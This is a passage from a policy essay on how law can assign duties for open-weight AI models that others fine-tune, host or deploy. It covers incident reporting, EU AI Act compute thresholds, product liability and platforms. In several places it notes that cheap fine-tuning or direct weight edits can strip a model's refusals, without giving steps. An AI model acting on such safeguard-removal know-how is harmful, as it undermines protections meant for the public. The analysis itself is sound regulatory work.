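This is 10% after one incident, 65% after ten and more than 99% after fifty.

Experience in medicine suggests that incident reports can prompt action even when most incidents go unreported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) and found that typically about 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. Yet in 1999, only 15 reports of bowel obstruction in infants led US health officials to advise doctors to stop giving RotaShield, a new vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it a few months later.

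Case A could work much the same way. If a fault in the original weights produces the same dosing error at many hospitals, some of them will probably notice and report it. But the reports must identify the underlying model. Otherwise a regulator could receive one complaint about each of 15 vendors' dosing programs and not realise that they all contain the same weights.

The formula may also be too optimistic, because the chances of each incident being reported aren't independent. If the error resembles the normal course of a disease, staff at every hospital may overlook it for the same reason, and 500 incidents could produce no reports. Even when staff do report the error, if it takes 15 reports to recognise a pattern and one incident in ten is reported, about 150 patients will receive a wrong dose first. A hospital that tests the model on old prescriptions might find the same error before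 it reaches any patient. Reporting is therefore valuable in case A mainly for the errors that such tests miss.

In case D there may be only one incident, and a report filed within 72 hours would still arrive after the deaths. It could help prevent a second attack by showing governments which materials to restrict and other developers which abilities to test for.

The most useful reports for case D would concern attempts that failed. Airlines learn much from near misses, which are far more common than crashes. If police arrested a group before it attacked and found an open-weight model on its computers, they could tell the provider how the group had modified the model and how much the model had helped. Neither state law would require anyone to report this, because the police aren't frontier developers and a plot that harms nobody generally isn't a critical safety incident.

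## Legal duties of modifiers, hosts and deployers

The hospital, the start-up and the hosting platform do not have to report under the American frontier laws, although each controls something that the upstream provider gave up by releasing the model. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that legal duties should go to whoever has control. Model developers would be responsible for testing and release, and repositories for showing where a model came from and whether its files are intact. Companies that build products with the model would be responsible for what they let it do, and users for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this with road safety, where governments set standards for cars, license drivers and, in many American states, let victims sue a bar that served a visibly drunk customer.

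The principle works well when the people in control can be found and would rather avoid the harm. Buytaert accepts that it may fail for a model that makes mass killing much easier, because release could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control over the model. In that case, a government could block publication if doing so would reduce the danger. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous.

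### Three ways to deal with modifications

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches to the risks that downstream developers add. One is for governments to regulate those developers directly. A regulator could then step in when someone made a dangerous change, without waiting for the upstream provider to act, and careful developers would know their legal duties. Even if developers only had to register, governments would learn who is modifying which models.

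The drawback of these duties is the number of people they would cover. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from about 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Small companies might leave the market because they can't afford to comply, or ignore the rules because they don't expect anyone to check. Some wouldn't know they had done anything wrong, like the start-up in case B, which weakened a model's safeguards while training it to discuss furniture.

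Alternatively, governments could make upstream providers reduce the risk from later modifications. A provider might have to test what its model can do after fine-tuning, screen customers who want to modify it, and leave a margin of safety for improvements that others make. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, and many providers already take some of these steps. But the regulator would have no power over the person who made the dangerous change. A provider that wasn't allowed to train on certain data could also set up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on that data.

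Williams and colleagues concede that many of these measures are impractical for open models. A provider that publishes weights can't screen or monitor the people who modify them. It can still test the model, filter the training data or decide not to publish, so for open weights this approach mostly strengthens the controls set before release.

The remaining approach is to pass no new regulation and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, which lets people sue for harm. Courts can deal with harms nobody predicted, but victims may struggle to prove what went wrong with a model they can't examine, and tort law develops slowly. Guidance is quicker to write, and a court might use it to decide what reasonable care means, but thousands of small developers may never read it.

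Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance, require upstream providers to account for likely modifications, and watch for harm before regulating downstream developers. In 2025 they found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

They also sketch a narrow set of duties for later use. These duties would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either had knowingly weakened its safeguards significantly or had another reason to think the risk might be unacceptable. The modifier would have to register, then show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken measures to contain it.

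The start-up would probably fall outside this scheme because it didn't know that its training had weakened the safeguards. The scheme would cover the anonymous uploader in case C, who strips a model's safeguards on purpose, but that uploader wouldn't register. The duty to register could still be useful, because it would give platforms a legal reason to remove unregistered models whose safeguards had been stripped.

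### What the EU asks of the original provider

The EU places most of the legal duties it imposes on upstream providers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it for the authorities, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The provider must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, how to integrate it and what kind of data went into it.

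Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from supplying either set of documentation and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add others to the category.

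In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission explains that a provider can't remove a model from the systemic-risk category by pointing to the model's safeguards. This is sensible for open-weight models, since other people can remove the safeguards.

To qualify for the exemption, a licence must let anyone use, change and share the model without paying. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, and neither does one that requires large companies to get separate permission. But a provider may forbid especially dangerous uses and verify people's identity before they download the model without losing the exemption, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country.

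Below the systemic-risk threshold, a company that builds on an exempt model may learn less about it than a customer of a closed one. The provider still has to publish information about the model's abilities, limits and use. The EU reasons that people can examine the model for themselves and that open models help research and innovation. But a developer who has the weights doesn't automatically know which safety tests the provider ran on the model or how quickly fine-tuning removes its refusals.

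A provider outside the EU can sometimes avoid these duties by clearly forbidding use of its model in the EU. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. A small software vendor could then have to document training it didn't carry out and knows little about.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

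### One third of the original training

Under the AI Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when the person who fine-tunes it takes on a provider's duties. The Commission considers that this happens only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

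Developers can estimate this with a rule of thumb. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to run the model and four more to work out how to adjust it. The total is roughly

**6 × parameters × tokens**

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. The table shows how much fine-tuning would use that third.

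| Tokens used to fine-tune the model | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.2 × 10^18 | 0.0002% |
| 300 million | 1.26 × 10^20 | 0.006% |
| 100 billion | 4.2 × 10^22 | 2% |
| 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | 100% |

If the start-up trained the model on 10 million tokens of furniture data, it used about one 500,000th of the computing power that would make it a provider. That training may still have removed many of the model's refusals. The second row shows the amount of text O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to restore dangerous biology knowledge to their filtered models. Someone who did the same to this model would also be far below the threshold. Some methods of removing refusals edit the weights directly and involve almost no training.

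Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the modifications that matter most fall below the line. The problem extends to modifications that make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Davidson and colleagues of ways to improve models after their main training. Most of these methods raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost.

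A modifier that doesn't know how much computing power the original model took to train, and can't estimate it, has to use a fixed figure instead. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22. That is about one-sixtieth of the threshold in the example, but still about 8,000 times the computing power used for the furniture training.

There are decent reasons for the one-third rule. Someone who trains a model on trillions of new tokens has used a lot of other people's writing, so it makes sense to ask them for a copyright policy and a description of the data. Tying the threshold to the size of the original training run also avoids penalising people who modify large models, which take more compute to train on the same data. These reasons support using compute to decide who should document new training data, but not to decide who has made a model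 less safe.

A modifier that crosses the threshold usually has to document only its own changes. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and that it may change its approach. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An official could argue that someone who removes the safeguards from a systemic-risk model has significantly changed its systemic risk, however little compute that took. But this would surprise most developers, because the Commission says in its FAQ that they become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", specifically above the one-third compute threshold.

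Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes how providers and licensees can settle by contract who will be responsible for compliance after a modification. This is practical for a private transfer, but the provider of an open-weight model doesn't know most of the people it would need to negotiate with.

### Criteria based on risk

Regulators could judge a modification by its effect on the model instead of the compute it used. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose a hybrid test in which compute is only one element. According to the summary in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), they would class a system prompt or minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and extensive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from feedback and jailbreaking as substantial.

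Their categories would cover the uploader in case C, who has in effect jailbroken the model permanently. They might still miss the start-up in case B, because its fine-tuning was technically minor even though the effect was serious. A test of the effect would suit that case better. For example, the law could require any company that publishes a derivative to test it on a standard set of dangerous requests and report how often it refuses. The start-up would then discover the damage before anyone downloaded its model.

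Such a rule would take little work to follow, and Williams and colleagues already suggest that upstream providers supply tests for modified models. As with other tests, a developer could train its model to pass, and a model might refuse everything in the test but help with a danger that the test left out. Williams and colleagues also concede that if developers must judge whether a risk is unacceptable, they will be unsure whether the law applies to them. A compute threshold is more predictable but does not cover the start-up.

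A deployer can make a model more capable without fine-tuning it, by giving it tools or letting it use more computing power on each answer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold rule attaches a duty to computing power used this way. To cover these changes, the law has to regulate the product in which the model is used.

### Turning a model into a product

The AI Act does this for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and medical devices. Article 25 makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. In case A, in which a hospital adapts a model to suggest drug doses, the amount of fine-tuning wouldn't matter. If the dosing system counts as a high-risk medical device, whoever turned the model into that device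 would have to manage its risks, document it and make sure it keeps records.

European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, requires the original system's provider to supply the new provider with technical documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the terms could be enough to remove the duty.

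Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its components, and the amendment explicitly lists AI models among those components. The agreement must set out the information and technical access that the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

Formally, a medical software vendor that downloads a general-purpose open-weight model needs a written agreement with the company that published it. This seems hard to arrange, because the publisher may never have heard of the vendor and has little reason to sign. If regulators enforce this requirement, vendors may have to choose models whose publishers offer support, which would make an open-weight release more like a private transfer.

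According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the high-risk rules do not apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for safety components in products that other EU laws already regulate.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system for that purpose. A provider also breaks the ban if it lacks reasonable safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result that people can get without significant technical modification. Users break the ban by using a system to make such images.

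The ban puts duties on both those who supply a system and those who misuse it, regardless of compute. For open weights, much will depend on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Stripping a model's safeguards changes its behaviour a great deal but may take only a few hours. If that counts as significant, the upstream provider is largely protected from liability and the person who published the stripped version is responsible. That person may have a defence too, because the Act's definition of supplying a product requires commercial activity, which a hobbyist might not be engaged in.

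### Negligence and defective products

Legal duties also come from the ordinary law on compensation. Suppose a company builds a homework assistant for children on the start-up's furniture model. A 14-year-old asks it how to make fireworks, gets an answer the original model would have refused to give, and suffers serious burns.

The family could sue for negligence. Its best claim is probably against the homework company, which sold a chatbot to children and should have tested the chatbot's answers. The claim against the start-up is weaker but plausible, since researchers have known for years that harmless fine-tuning can damage safeguards. The upstream provider knew this too, but the model it published refused the question, and it didn't control what the other two companies did later.

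The EU's revised Product Liability Directive removes the need to prove carelessness. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay compensation for deaths and injuries caused by defective products. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for the whole product.

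The homework company is therefore the most likely to have to pay. The start-up may also be liable, depending partly on whether it published its model as a commercial activity. It charged nothing, but a court might well decide that the release was commercial if the start-up hoped to attract customers.

The other question is whether the start-up counts as a manufacturer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it becomes one. The directive relies on product-safety rules to define a substantial modification. Where those rules set no threshold, a change is substantial if the manufacturer hadn't foreseen it and it made the product more dangerous. If a court borrowed the Commission's one-third figure, the furniture training would be far too small to count. Under the general test it might be enough, although the start-up could reply that the upstream provider had foreseen it.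 A court might also treat the start-up as a manufacturer because it published the model under its own name.

The upstream provider would argue that the model wasn't defective when it was released. The family could answer that people were always going to fine-tune the model, so safeguards that disappear after ordinary fine-tuning were defective from the start. If a court accepted this, providers would have a strong reason to make safeguards last or withhold the weights. The argument is untested, and it would be easier to make against a provider that gave no warning.

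Williams and colleagues worry that victims can't find out enough about a model to prove their case. The directive partly deals with this by letting a court order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can make similar presumptions when the technical details are too complicated for the victim to prove.

In case A, by contrast, if the hospital bought its dosing software, an injured patient could claim against the vendor without proving negligence. The vendor could not avoid liability by arguing that the model in the software was free. If the hospital adapted the model itself, the patient would probably rely on national medical negligence law.

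A company that modified a product has a defence if the defect was in a part it didn't change. This is easy to apply to a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but much harder to apply to a model, because fine-tuning can adjust billions of weights by small amounts and nobody can identify which part makes the model give a wrong dose.

In case C, the pensioners who lost their savings would get nothing under the directive, which covers death, injury and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses. They would have to sue the fraudsters, or persuade a national court that the uploader or somebody else had been negligent.

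### Platforms, cloud companies and large buyers

When regulators can't find the person who modified a model, they may be able to find a company that the person relied on.

| Company | What it can do | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model platform | Label, restrict or remove a listing, and close the uploader's account | Existing copies, other websites and files that people share directly |
| Cloud company that runs models for customers | Check who its customers are, filter requests and end the service | Customers who switch to rented servers or their own machines |
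| Cloud company that only rents out servers | Check who is paying and end the rental | Usually the content of the work, unless the customer reveals it |
| Large buyer | Refuse models that lack tests or a clear history | Anyone who doesn't want to sell to it |

Hosting platforms have fairly light duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that uploads its model to somebody else's repository remains the provider, so Hugging Face doesn't take on a provider's duties by hosting the file. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service can lose its liability protection if it learns of illegal content and leaves it up, but a text model that no longer refuses dangerous requests isn't generally illegal in itself.

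Lawmakers can change that for particular kinds of model. Williams and colleagues mention a British bill that would create an offence covering AI models optimised to make child sexual abuse material. Once possessing or supplying a file is a crime, a platform has a clear reason to delete it and doesn't need to ask how each user intends to use it. This works for models with one obviously criminal purpose. The model in case C can write a persuasive email for a fraudster or a charity, so it would be much harder to define in a criminal statute.

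California's coming rule against platforms knowingly hosting generators that don't mark their images, video or audio will have the same limited reach. Reporting a non-compliant image generator could make it hard for the platform to claim it didn't know, but the rule doesn't cover the fraudsters' text model.

Platforms could also check who is downloading a model. That would discourage some casual misuse and give investigators a list of names, but anyone with a verified account could still pass the file to others. Checks are most useful when a platform first offers a model that few people have.

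Cloud companies can do more when they run the model themselves, as Amazon does with Bedrock, because they can filter customers' requests. A company that only rents out servers may know little beyond the customer's name and how many chips the customer is using. That information would help it notice somebody training a large model, but it wouldn't help with the furniture data, which would take a single chip about three hours at 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Stripping a model's safeguards can take even less chip time.

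Large buyers can set conditions without a new law because sellers want their business. A hospital chain could refuse to buy any dosing product unless the vendor names the underlying model and shows test results for the version it sells. A government could do the same across thousands of contracts. This would give companies like the start-up a commercial reason to test their models after fine-tuning.

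A much blunter condition would exclude models by country of origin. Buytaert cites an Axios report that US officials had considered measures that could restrict American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The US government could also put such a restriction in its own contracts.

A model's origin matters if the worry is dependence on China or a hidden weakness that a Chinese company might exploit, but it is a poor guide to the harms in the four cases. A ban would exclude a Chinese model that had passed every test but allow an American one that nobody had tested since a contractor fine-tuned it. Contractors would also need to know whether an American derivative of a Chinese model counts as Chinese, and they would often have to rely on incomplete records to answer. The ban would not affect the fraudsters in case C or the group planning a deadly attack in case D, because they don't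 bid for federal contracts.

### Copies on private computers

A company that runs a model on its own machines can still be subject to the law. The hospital in case A keeps its model in its own building, but regulators can inspect the hospital and patients can sue it. Legal duties apply to the hospital because of what it does, whether or not the upstream provider can see its copy of the model.

Legal duties work much less well when nobody knows who has a copy of the model. A 70-billion-parameter model compressed to four bits per weight takes up about 35 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a high-end laptop. Gomes notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio make it easy to run compressed models on consumer hardware. After the download, the user doesn't need a platform, a cloud account or a supplier who might ask questions.

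The fraudsters in case C are already breaking the law, so another legal duty would add little unless it helped someone find them. The group in case D has decided to commit murder and has its own hardware. A platform might have refused the download if the group had used its own name and given reason for suspicion. Once the group has the file, it no longer needs any of the companies in the table.

Gomes proposes building controls into chips, which could keep a verifiable record of training runs and limit how much computing they do for unverified work. In principle, these controls could apply even to private computers. But Gomes acknowledges that a large stock of older hardware lacks these features, and that chips that report on their owners raise serious questions about civil liberties. The limits would also have to be extremely low to stop people from stripping safeguards, and requiring permission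 for three hours of fine-tuning would hinder a great many students and researchers.
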